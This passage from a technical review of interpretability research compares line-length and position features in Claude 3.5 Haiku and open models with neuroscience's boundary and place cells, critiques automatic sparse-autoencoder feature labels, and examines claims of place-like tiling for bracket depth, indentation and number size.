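The researchers tested the plane the same way as the character count. Removing the plane greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminium example, where 8 characters remain and the next word needs 10, replacing the activity with the average for another distance changed the probability of a line break. Both experiments show that Haiku uses its estimate of the remaining space, but they do not measure how much each head contributes to that estimate.

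### Whether the next word fits

The boundary features respond at their preferred distance whether the next word is "tin" or "aluminum", so the model still has to account for the word's length. Features in later layers do this. Break predictors are active when the likely next word is too long for the remaining space, and they raise the probability of a newline. Break suppressors are active when the word would only just fit, and they lower that probability. In the "aluminum" example, the two strongest inputs to the main break predictor were a boundary feature and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum".

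To see how the model combines the number of remaining characters with the length of the next token, the group averaged the activity about 90 per cent of the way through the model for each value of each quantity from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and are only moderately curved.

Suppose each quantity had a single direction, given by perpendicular unit vectors u for the remaining space r and w for the word length n. The activity would contain ru + nw, and its dot product with u − w would be r − n. The word fits if this is zero or more, so a flat boundary separates the two decisions. With 8 characters left and 10 needed, the result is −2 and the line has to break. If both quantities used the same direction, the model would have only their sum, and 8 left with 10 needed would look the same as 10 left with 8 needed. Opposite directions would preserve r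 − n but not the two separate values.

On real text, a flat boundary drawn from the averages predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Given one random token followed by a newline and one followed by something else, this rule scores the first higher 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some errors come from reducing the activity to three dimensions, and others from Haiku's mistaken guesses about the next word.

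The rule is also incomplete because it covers only the next token, and many words consist of several. Gurnee and colleagues expect some further mechanism for these. A more thorough method would shift the probability of every word too long to fit onto the newline and leave the relative probabilities of the other words unchanged. Haiku does not seem to do this. When the researchers removed the newlines from a text, the words Haiku predicted where a line had ended were quite different from those it predicted in the original. Some break predictors also lower the probability of long tokens in general, which is useful because the next word has to be short if the line continues.

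### Comparing the features with boundary cells

The response profiles match well. In both the brain and the model, a family of units with different preferred distances responds to an edge, and those distances stay the same when the space changes size. Border cells kept firing along the edges when experimenters stretched the enclosure, and Haiku's boundary features still respond at the same distance from the line limit when the text is wider. Most boundary vector cells respond to a drop as they do to a wall, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that a boundary head can likewise use other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars, because it matches positions regardless of which symbol it copies.

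By this standard, the character-count features resemble boundary vector cells too, because each responds around a fixed distance from the start of the line, and features for greater distances respond over wider ranges, just as σ increases with distance in the boundary-vector model. The term "place cell" conveys that the features tile the line, but "boundary cell for the start of the line" would better describe how they respond when the line width changes.

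Haiku's mechanism differs from anything known about boundary cells. A rat can see or touch a wall, and its boundary cells can respond to a new edge within the first minute. Haiku uses a dot product to compare two stored quantities instead of sensing an edge, and one of those quantities is available only after a line has ended.

The limit can also be uncertain. In the aluminium example, the two lines before the last one have 49 and 47 characters. The 49-character line had no room for "the", which needs 4 more, so judging from these lines, the limit could be anywhere from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would just fit. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines, but suggest that it may use the longest one or an average weighted towards recent ones.

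An animal could in principle make a similar comparison. If a rat knew the length of a box and tracked its distance from one wall, it could subtract to find its distance from the other. The vector trace cells show that some boundary responses draw on memory, although remembering where a bottle stood does not require subtraction. A stronger test would be to record boundary vector cells with long preferred distances in darkness, where the rat could neither see nor touch the wall. When Stewart and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether the cells would fire under these conditions.

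The barrier test could also be adapted for Haiku. Suppose a document contained some lines of 50 characters and others of 80, followed by one long line. If a boundary head could match the current character count against any earlier newline, a feature that responds most strongly when 5 characters remain would respond twice in the long line, near characters 45 and 75. If Haiku first combined the earlier widths into a single width, the feature would respond once. Gurnee and colleagues did not study documents with varying line widths.

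The term "boundary cell" is more specific than "near the end of the line" because it implies a preferred distance from the limit and predicts that the response will move with the limit. This helps to separate features that all seem related to newlines. For example, one family in Haiku is active after a line has ended early and indicates how many characters were left. That count helps to predict the next word, which was presumably too long for the remaining space. Labeling these features "newline" or "end of line" would not distinguish them from boundary features or break predictors. The term "boundary cell" can also mislead, since it suggests a sensed edge and a preferred direction. Haiku's features need a distance but no direction, because a line of text has only one limit ahead.

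The term does not explain how these responses arise, and a list of features explains it only piece by piece. When Gurnee and colleagues first traced one boundary head, the strongest pair was a width feature for lines of 40–60 characters and a count feature for 35–50. With ten features for each quantity, there would be 100 pairs to describe. A single shift along the curve describes them all and shows why the head works at every line width. The geometry also led the group to predict that there had to be other boundary heads, because one head could not produce a curved output by itself, and they then found them.

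## Position features in open models and the written labels they were given

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so researchers elsewhere cannot repeat the line-breaking experiments on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) searched for the same position signal in models that anyone can download, and found features with tuning curves much like Haiku's. They also compared the curves with the labels that language models had written for the same features. The labels often left out the connection with position.

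### Line breaking in five model families

Sinii and Balagansky took 1,000 web documents without line breaks and wrapped them at 150 characters, which gave at least ten lines per document. At the end of each line, they checked whether the model's most likely next token contained a newline. Tokens that combine a newline with other characters also counted, because models split text differently. To locate the position signal, they trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of characters since the last newline.

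| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe fit (R²) | Layer of best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (whole Gemma 3 family) | 0.491 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not reported | 0.791 | 5 |

GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model at about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 19.7 per cent of the breaks. Pythia-410m, less than a third of that size, predicted 63.8 per cent. Sinii and Balagansky conclude that size alone is not enough, and suggest that the training data explain the difference. But the two families also differ in other ways. For example, Pythia encodes token order with RoPE, while GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position. Isolating the effect of the data would require training one architecture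 on both datasets.

The percentages measure only the share of actual line breaks that a model predicted, so a model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100%. The strong models do not seem to do this, since their newline probability rises at the expected places in the sample texts. Even a model that counted perfectly would miss some breaks, because the next word is often uncertain and the line width can't be determined until the first line has ended.

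In Haiku, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. None of the open models came close to that fit, and none had its best layer among the first two. If counts were spread evenly along the line, Gemma-2-9B's fit would mean a typical error of about 16 characters, compared with 5 for Haiku.

However, a linear probe can understate how well a model represents position. Suppose the activity moved once around a circle between the start and end of a line. The angle would give the position perfectly, but the best weighted sum of the two coordinates would have an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61. Adding waves that oscillate two and three times as fast would raise this to 0.83. Similarly, in the plane where its average activity varies most, the activity of Llama 3.1 8B turns once about every 155 characters, close to the line width. Sinii and Balagansky used only this width, so it is not known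 whether a turn would take fewer characters in narrower text.

This may partly explain why a better probe fit does not always come with higher accuracy. Pythia-160m has a slightly better fit than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer breaks. Predicting a break also takes more than knowing the position.

### Features that peak partway along the line

To find individual features, Sinii and Balagansky used sparse autoencoders that other groups had published for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. They chose the layer with the best probe fit, averaged each feature's activation at every character count, and ranked the features by how much this average varied.

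Several of the top features had hill-shaped tuning curves. Llama's feature 126269 ranked fourth and peaked near 62 characters, and Gemma's feature 44341 ranked fifth and peaked near 69. GPT-2's curves were less clean and more concentrated at the ends of the line. In each model, the peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the full range from 0 to 149. Sinii and Balagansky infer that the models represent position with a bank of tuned features instead of a single counter.

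The result extends the finding in Haiku to other models and to dictionaries that anyone can inspect. It does not show that the models use these features to break lines, because Sinii and Balagansky did not remove or alter the signal as Gurnee and colleagues did. The ranking also favours features with large activations, so it could miss features with small activations that track position just as closely.

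Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for position features in Gemma 2 2B among features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. They calculated the rank correlation between the activity along each feature's direction and the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text. Rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. It suits features that strengthen steadily, but it would have missed many of the hills, because a hill in the middle of the range rises as much as it falls and so has a correlation with position of about zero.

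Sun and colleagues also found that the features they had identified by their correlation with distance from the last newline did not respond to newlines added for formatting. These features seem to track real paragraph breaks, for which newlines are only a proxy. Researchers can therefore find a feature through its correlation with one variable when it actually tracks another.

### Labels on Neuronpedia

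Neuronpedia is a public website with a page for each feature in many published dictionaries, often with one or more automatic labels. In the dictionary that contains Llama's feature 126269, GPT-4o mini labelled a different feature "names referenced in the text". Neuronpedia lists no label for another feature in that dictionary. A feature from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B has conflicting labels. One is "phrases and words related to explanations or definitions", while another describes the first word after an unusual spacing character. An experimenter could test which label fits by putting such a character before a word unrelated to explanations or definitions.

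These examples show what written labels usually look like, though none of them is a position feature. Sinii and Balagansky call the labels of their position features "only partially aligned" with the tuning curves. They add that such labels often sound plausible, but they do not count how many were wrong.

An accurate label can also fail to identify a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled. Of these, 82.1 per cent shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". McCann calculated that knowing a feature's label leaves a reader about as uncertain as choosing among seven features. The experts had labelled many features in the same conceptual area, so the rate of shared labels could be lower in a random sample. McCann expects automatic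 labels to overlap even more, but did not test them.

### Why the strongest examples hide a position code

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) labelled each feature by prompting Llama 3.1 70B to describe concisely what 40 excerpts had in common. Each excerpt was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. The researchers expected this pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text.

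Position in a line is often such a feature. At about 4 characters per token, a token 62 characters into a line is roughly the sixteenth after the newline. If the active token can be anywhere in the excerpt, only about half of the excerpts include the newline. If the feature peaks beyond about 125 characters, none of them do. The Neuronpedia pages for the Llama dictionary use passages of 128 tokens, which can contain several short lines, but a labeller would still have to count characters.

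Choosing the strongest examples makes a position feature harder to recognize. Suppose a feature's activation is the value of its tuning curve, which peaks at 1, plus variation of typically 0.2 from other properties of the text. Among millions of tokens, the ten strongest activations might reach 1.8. Those tokens would all be near the peak, but the other 0.8 would come from something else, such as the text being a court ruling. The labeller would see ten court rulings and might label the feature "legal text". The photographs of clocks that most strongly activate one curve detector could mislead in the same way.

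Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest examples were specific but missed the feature's weaker activations. Labels based on examples from all levels of activation covered more of the range, but some were too vague to be useful. Researchers still use both methods. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) takes the ten sentences with the highest activations, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to five examples from each quarter of the activation range. Weaker examples would reveal a position code only if the labeller could also see how far each one was from the last newline.

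A labeller could instead run its own tests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats every feature description as a hypothesis and lists methods for testing it, including automated agents and deliberately chosen counterexamples. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) revises its descriptions after experiments. One of its tools places candidate tokens in short templates, such as the word "The" followed by the token. This can show which words activate a feature, but the templates are too short to place a token 62 characters into a line. To find a position feature, the agent would have to keep the word the same and vary the amount of text before it.

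Dozens of features in Haiku seemed vaguely related to newlines, and they posed the same problem until Gurnee and colleagues tested them on synthetic text. The group suspects that better labels from agents would have sped up the work. But an agent would still need to think of the right variables, which the group's first probes missed.

### One feature in three descriptions

Llama's feature 126269 illustrates how much a reader can predict from each kind of description. Sinii and Balagansky give its peak but no figures for its width or its neighbours, so the example below assumes a Gaussian curve with a width of 15 characters, and neighbouring features of the same height and width that peak at 40 and 85.

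| Description | Wording | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Concept label | Position in the line | The activation depends on where in the line a token is. |
| Tuning description | Tuned to characters since the last newline; peak 62, width 15; neighbours at 40 and 85 | The activation is 0.61 of its maximum at 47 and 77 characters, and 0.14 at 32 and 92. The feature and its later neighbour are equally active at about 73.5. |
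| Plain English with numbers | The feature is most active 62 characters after a line break. It falls to about three-fifths of its maximum 15 characters to either side, and to about a seventh at 30. Two features with the same pattern are most active at 40 and 85 characters. | The same as for the tuning description |

The concept label would also fit a feature that peaks at 120 characters, or one that strengthens steadily along the line. The other two descriptions rule these out. They also let a reader predict the effect of inserting ten characters earlier in the line, whereas the label suggests only that something might change. A token at 62 characters would move to 72, so the feature's activation should fall from 1 to 0.80, while that of the neighbouring feature at 85 should rise from 0.31 to 0.69.

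All these predictions depend on having the right variable, and Sinii and Balagansky's data do not settle what it is. Their lines were all about 150 characters long, so a token 62 characters from the start was about 88 from the end. The same tuning curve is therefore compatible with at least three variables, which make different predictions for narrower text:

| Variable | Peak in 150-character lines | Expected peak in 100-character lines |
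|---|---|---|
| Characters since the last newline | 62 | 62 |
| Characters left in the line | 62 | 12 |
| Fraction of the line completed | 62 | 41 |

A feature that tracked the number of characters left in the line would resemble a boundary cell, and one that tracked the fraction of the line would resemble a place field that stretches with the box. Gurnee and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities in Haiku because they used many line widths. The feature might also count tokens instead of characters, which could be tested with a text that has unusually long words. A tuning description is useful here because it specifies which variable to test, though it may specify the wrong one.

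### Whether the terms only abbreviate plain English

In the table, the plain-English version supports every prediction that the tuning description does. For a single feature, the neuroscience terms therefore shorten the description without adding content. The description is more useful than the label because it includes numbers.

The neuroscience terms still give writers a useful checklist of a variable, a peak and a width. Paulo and colleagues did not ask for any of these in their prompt. They could have done so in everyday words, for example by asking whether the activation depends on a distance or an amount, and at what value it is highest.

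Claims about a whole family of features can also be restated in plain words. "The features tile the line" means that wherever a token falls on the line, at least one feature is active. "Their receptive fields dilate" means that features with later peaks are active over longer ranges. The restatements are longer, but a reader can test them in the same way.

Such claims get lost when each feature receives its own label, because they describe relations between features. McCann proposes a score that would identify labels too general to distinguish similar features. A judge who knows the label reads texts that each activate only one of two similar features, and tries to tell which texts belong to which feature. For the features that peak at 62 and 85 characters, the label "position in the line" would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. "About 62 characters after a line break" could score much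 higher if the judge can count the characters.

Ten separate descriptions with numbers would distinguish the features, and a patient reader could work out from them that the features tile the line. But the descriptions would give no reason to expect an eleventh feature. We can predict a missing feature from a gap between two peaks only if we make a claim about the whole family. Such a claim led Gorton to look for the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1, and it works equally well in plain English.

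Restating a term in plain language can also show that it implies more than anyone has tested. "Population code" usually suggests two separate claims, that the features jointly determine the count and that later parts of the network read the count from them. Sinii and Balagansky found peaks across the line, which support the first claim, but they did not test the second.

### New words for machine concepts

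Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose instead to invent words for the concepts that machines use. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and worry that a familiar label leads researchers to see a match between human and machine concepts where there is none. One of their examples is a unit in an OpenAI network whose activity correlated with the sentiment of a text. They would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one.

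A term like "count" with a subscript M would also suit position in a line. "Character count" suggests an exact number, but in Haiku the count was off by about 5 characters and could start from "@@" as well as from a newline. "Place cell" suggests properties of the hippocampus. The subscripted term would leave open how exact the count is, where it starts, and whether it has those properties.

Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that existing words are enough. They accept that ordinary language can probably describe any concept, but argue that long descriptions hamper communication. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house each time they mentioned one, and could not form words such as "houseboat". Researchers can likewise combine "tuning curve" with other words, or speak of "tuning width". Physiologists have also already defined the tuning curve, established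 how to measure it and worked out its mathematics. A new word has none of these at first, and the person who coins it has to explain it in existing words.

Hewitt and colleagues' method is also better suited to naming behaviours than individual features. They add one new token to a model's vocabulary and train only that token's vector, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In one test, they asked a Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9. It mostly guessed 5 or 7, and had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the right number within 100 guesses. A new word trained to mean "diverse" made the guesses much more varied. A word learned this way refers to whatever distinguishes the preferred responses. Since many features contribute to the same line break, examples of line breaking would not be enough to name feature 126269 specifically.

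A follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested how well plain English can replace such words. The researchers trained words for seven kinds of response, such as flattering or single-sentence answers. They then asked the model what each word meant and put its description into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples, the descriptions 83 per cent, and the first synonym the model offered 25 per cent. The description clearly fell short for only one word, which made the model say "like" more often. It closed 32 per cent of the gap, compared with 103 per cent for the word itself.

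Some synonyms worked on models even though people would not have understood them. For example, asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A feature's label has to inform human readers, so it would not be enough for the label to work on a model.

A similar substitution test could still be useful for labels. Someone who has read only the label would write a text that should activate the feature strongly, and a researcher would measure the activation. Paulo and colleagues mention earlier scoring methods in which a language model writes the text. The writer would know where in the line to put the word if the label were "62 characters after a line break", but not if it were "position in the line".

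## Place-cell terms applied to bracket depth, indentation and number size

Researchers have extended the place-cell comparison from position in a line to other quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) report "place-cell feature tiling" for bracket nesting depth and for a token's column in a table. But the bracket features they show respond mainly at the shallowest and deepest levels, and a place-like family also needs features for the levels in between.

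### Four tasks and two tests

Bassi and Tomar studied Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on four tasks:

- bracket depth from 0 to 10, half in synthetic bracket strings and half in real source code
- indentation of Python code, from 0 to 5 levels of four spaces
- row and column in synthetic Markdown tables
- the order of magnitude of numbers in web text, where 0 means below 10, 1 means 10 to 99, and so on up to 8

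For the Gemma models, they used published dictionaries of about 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features at each of four layers. A feature's tuning curve was its average activation at each value of the variable. They kept features active on more than 5 per cent of tokens and took the 20 whose curves varied most. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its curve only rose or only fell, at least approximately.

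The table gives their counts for the layer with the most selective features. The third column, calculated from their definition, shows how many values a feature could respond to equally strongly and still count as selective, if the mean gives every value equal weight.

| Variable | Number of values | Most values a selective feature can cover equally | Selective, of 20 (2B / 9B) | Monotonic, of 20 (2B / 9B) |
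|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 11 | 3 | 15 / 9 | 4 / 5 |
| Indentation | 6 | 1 | 7 / 8 | 4 / 4 |
| Table row | 15 | 4 | 8 / 10 | 2 / 1 |
| Number size | 9 | 2 | 12 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

Bassi and Tomar give no such counts for table columns, and no published dictionary existed for Qwen3-4B. The evidence for tiling therefore comes from bracket depth in the two Gemma models. In the larger Gemma model, fewer features are selective for bracket depth than for number size or table rows.

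### What the tests detect

A feature that is active only at depth 0 easily passes the selectivity test. If its activation is 1 there and 0 at the other ten depths, its peak is 11 times its mean. But an ideal place-like feature can fail. For example, a Gaussian tuning curve that peaks at depth 5 with a width of two levels has a peak only 2.2 times its mean. With a width of one level, the ratio is 4.4 and the feature passes. An indentation feature of the same width that peaks at level 2 has a ratio of 2.4 and fails, because indentation has only six values. The counts are therefore not comparable between tasks.

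The monotonic test checks for activity that steadily rises or falls as the number grows. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, distinguish neurons that fire this way from neurons tuned to particular numbers. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found monotonic neurons in monkeys, for 2 to 32 items. They suggest that these neurons may provide input to the tuned ones.

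Place cells are tuned. A feature that peaks in the middle of the range rises and then falls, so it cannot be monotonic. In a clean tiling, only the features at the two ends would be monotonic. The lack of monotonic features for number size is therefore no evidence against tiling. Bassi and Tomar describe the tuning curves for number size as erratic, which is a better reason not to call these features place cells. The depth-0 feature, by contrast, has a curve that is monotonic and not erratic, since it falls once and never rises.

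### The bracket features

Bassi and Tomar plot three features from layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B as typical of place-cell tiling. One is a sharp detector for depth 0, one rises with depth, and one peaks at the maximum depth. They mention features that peak at specific depths, but show none that peaks in the middle of the range.

The average activity in that layer does not suggest tiling either. The averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 clearly stands apart. If different features were active at depths 3 and 8, those averages should differ too. (A large component common to all depths could hide small differences.)

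In the middle and late layers, a single direction accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variance among the eleven averages. One outlier could produce this result, because if ten averages coincided and the eleventh lay elsewhere, one direction would account for all the variance. Narrow, evenly spaced tuning curves would give a much lower figure, about a third for eleven Gaussian features with a width of one level and peaks at depths 0 to 10. Bassi and Tomar take the result as a replication of the curved manifold that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts in Haiku, although that manifold needed six directions to account for 95 per cent of the variance.

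Probes for bracket depth were right on at least 99 per cent of their training tokens but only 53 to 57 per cent of new ones. Guessing would give 9 per cent, so the activity contains some information about depth. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probes learned shortcuts from the type of bracket.

The same shortcut could produce some of the tuning curves. In strings made only of brackets and never more than 10 deep, with depth counted after each bracket, only a closing bracket can bring the depth to 0 and only an opening bracket can bring it to 10. A feature that responded to every opening bracket, whatever its depth, would be inactive at depth 0, active on roughly half the tokens at most depths, and active on all of them at depth 10, so its tuning curve would peak at the maximum depth.

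Deep nesting is rare in real code, so mixing code with synthetic strings adds another problem. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) counted brackets in 2,000 chunks of Python code and found only 7 of 16 possible depths. The deepest values in Bassi and Tomar's data therefore probably come mostly from the synthetic strings. A feature that responds to long runs of brackets would then appear tuned to deep nesting.

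The depth-0 detector may not track bracket depth. It and three other features that respond mainly to the value 0 are also among the top 20 features for other tasks in Gemma-2-2B. Bassi and Tomar call these "beginning of structure" features.

### Does local computability explain the differences?

Bassi and Tomar propose that a variable produces a clean one-dimensional manifold when the model can compute it from the token's identity, as with bracket depth and table columns. Indentation and table rows instead require information from several positions, and number size requires the model to extract meaning.

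Bracket depth does not belong in the first group, because the same opening bracket can be at depth 1 in one text and depth 6 in another. Jiang notes that depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A column number likewise depends on how many vertical bars precede it in the row. The current token is only a clue, though it may be enough to separate depth 0 from the rest in the earliest layers.

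Haiku's character count is the opposite kind of counterexample. It depends on every token since the last newline, yet its features tile the line cleanly, so needing information from many positions does not prevent tiling. The proposal fits the number of dimensions better. Indentation in the Gemma models needs two or three directions to reach 90 per cent of the variance, which makes it more like the character count than bracket depth is.

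A network can also track nesting without place-like features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with most weights fixed at zero on Python code, which made the models' circuits easier to trace. In one model, an attention head detects opening square brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text, and writes the result to a single channel of the residual stream, where a larger value means deeper nesting. A later head applies a threshold to this value to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

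This is a monotonic code, and its errors come from the averaging. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model did fail to close long nested lists properly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit only has to tell flat lists from nested ones, so it does not show how a model would represent eleven depths.

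### Number size may need a different variable

Bassi and Tomar found no coherent manifold for number size, but their variable was the order of magnitude, which groups 100 with 999 and separates 999 from 1,000. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that the logarithm of a number explains 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in dissimilarity between number representations, while the number of digits explains only 8 to 15 per cent.

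*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found sinusoidal representations of numbers in six models from three families. Suppose a feature responds to numbers that end in 3. Its tuning curve would have one clear peak if plotted against the last digit, but could easily look erratic if plotted against order of magnitude, because it would then depend on which numbers, such as years and prices, are common in the text.

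### Twist scores in Qwen3-4B

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that shift one curve of counts along another. Bassi and Tomar looked for similar operations by giving each head a twist score. They measured the distance between the average activity for each pair of values, before and after applying the head's query weights. The score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so it is 0 if the weights keep the distances in the same proportions.

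For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.33 in Gemma-2-9B. For number size, the highest scores were 0.72, 0.21 and 0.29, respectively. Bassi and Tomar describe Qwen's twisting as 4 to 10 times stronger, but Qwen's scores here are only 2.4 to 3.8 times the Gemma scores.

A high score shows that distances changed but doesn't show whether the change was useful. Bassi and Tomar therefore also checked whether the values stayed in order along the main direction after the projection. In Qwen's strongest twisting heads, the rank correlation was at least 0.77 for indentation and at most 0.23 for number size. With only six indentation levels, a random order would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.77, positive or negative, about one time in ten, so the indentation result is weak evidence about any single head.

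Extremely large activity at a few tokens could account for part of the difference. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that such activity emerges at a single layer in models from several families. In Qwen3-4B, the activity at the first token of a text becomes hundreds of times larger at layer 7 and stays large in later layers. Qwen3-4B adds no special start token, so this first token belongs to the text and can have an indentation level. In models that add one, the large activity may fall on the start token instead. Suppose one in 200 tokens at indentation 0 is a first token, with a vector 400 times as long as the others. It would contribute about twice as much to the average for that level as all the other tokens together. That average would lie far from the other five, and a single direction would hold nearly all the variance. Bassi and Tomar report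 such a jump for indentation in the middle layers of Qwen. A head that ignored this direction would get a high twist score without computing anything about indentation. Bassi and Tomar do not say whether they excluded first tokens, and repeating the analysis without them would test this explanation.

### What the patching experiment tests

Bassi and Tomar also patched each token's activity, replacing only the part along the three main directions with that of a token with a different value. In Qwen3-4B, this reduced the accuracy of the indentation probe from 0.90 to 0.38. Changing three random directions made almost no difference. In their abstract, they write that patching "causally confirms" that these subspaces carry task-relevant information. In the full paper, they say the experiment tests where the information is concentrated, not whether the model uses it to write text.

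Even Bassi and Tomar's conclusion that the directions are necessary for linear decoding needs another check, because they do not report retraining their probes after patching. Jiang removed the direction that a probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 small networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's, so the information had survived elsewhere in the activity.

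Whether a model uses depth can depend on its task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. The correct closing bracket depends on the type of the last bracket still open, not on how many are open. Removing the directions that encoded depth had little effect, but blocking attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Removing a depth direction did bring accuracy close to zero in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. One could test whether Gemma uses depth by changing the represented depth from 2 to 3 and checking whether the model writes an extra closing bracket.

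### Minimum evidence for a place-like family

Neuroscientists have several tests for place cells, and different tests can select different neurons. Zhang, Donoghue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans*, compared two of them on recordings from rats. One set a threshold on spatial information, which mainly reflects the contrast between peak and average firing, much as Bassi and Tomar's selectivity test does. The other measured how consistently firing varied with location across trials. In these recordings, 57.5 per cent of the neurons passed both tests, and another 35.4 per cent passed only one.

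Many studies therefore combine several criteria. For a bat neuron to count as a place cell, *Natural switches in behaviour rapidly modulate hippocampal coding* required it to have more spatial information than in 99 per cent of versions with its spikes shifted in time. The cell also had to fire at least 50 spikes and have a field in which it fired on at least five laps or 20 per cent of the laps with spikes, whichever was greater.

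A place cell may have its field at the end of a track, so a depth-0 detector could belong to a place-like family, but it cannot be the main evidence for one. Researchers should plot the whole family in order of peak. The peaks should cover the middle of the range, such as bracket depths 3, 5 and 7, and the responses of neighbouring features should overlap.

The peaks should also reappear in texts not used to select the features, and more features should pass this test than when the labels are shuffled. These checks are needed because choosing the 20 most variable curves from thousands favours chance peaks at rare values. The tuning should remain when the token and the type of text are held constant, for example when the plot includes only opening parentheses in real code. The features' activations should also be enough to tell neighbouring values apart in new text, such as depth 5 from depth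 6.

Place-cell terms need not be reserved for features shown to affect the model's output, since O'Keefe named place cells for where they fired, before anyone knew how the rat used them. Testing whether the model uses the features requires a separate experiment. Until the bracket features meet the other requirements, "active at depth 0" and "rises with depth" describe the published curves more accurately than "place-cell tiling".

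## Population codes and the features of sparse autoencoders

Even a complete family of overlapping tuning curves may be a product of the sparse autoencoder rather than the model's own population code. The model may contain only a smooth curve, which the autoencoder divides into pieces. We can see how much depends on the autoencoder by keeping that smooth curve fixed and changing the features that describe it.

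### One circle, two sets of features

Suppose a model represents an angle t, such as the time on a 24-hour clock, as the point (cos t, sin t) on a circle. A dictionary can rebuild this circle exactly from four features that point along the two axes, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each feature has the activation ReLU(cos(t − c)), where c is the angle of its direction. The activation peaks at c and falls to zero 90° to either side. Each axis needs two features because activations cannot be negative.

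Another dictionary could use twelve local detectors, one every 30°, with the activation

1.87 × ReLU(cos(t − c) − 0.707).

The threshold of 0.707 turns off a detector when the point is more than 45° from its preferred angle, and the factor of 1.87 gives the rebuilt points roughly the right length. For example, the point at 20° is (0.94, 0.34). The half-wave features at 0° and 90° have activations of 0.94 and 0.34 and rebuild it exactly. The local detectors at 0°, 30° and 60° have activations of 0.43, 0.52 and 0.11, and their directions, weighted by these activations, add up to (0.94, 0.35).

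| | Four half-wave features | Twelve local detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each feature | 90° to either side | 45° to either side |
| Usually active at once | 2 | 3 |
| Length of the rebuilt vector (true length 1) | 1 | 0.93 to 1.06 |
| Average sum of the activations | 1.27 | 1.08 |

Both sets of features represent the same circle, but only the local detectors look like a family of place cells. The set an autoencoder learns depends on its training objective, which often includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the total loss is about 0.13 for the half-wave features and about 0.11 for the local detectors, so training would favour the detectors despite their small errors.

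TopK autoencoders have no such penalty but keep only the k largest activations. With k = 2, the half-wave features reconstruct the input perfectly. With k = 1 and no thresholds, four directions would explain 82 per cent of the variance and twelve would explain 98 per cent. Changing one setting, such as k, can therefore make local tuning curves appear or disappear.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

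Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder captures a curve when a small, fixed group of features can reconstruct every point on it. The group needs about as many features as there are dimensions in the space the curve spans. A circle needs two if activations can be negative. The half-wave features are the non-negative version of this solution, in which each pair of opposite features acts as one axis.

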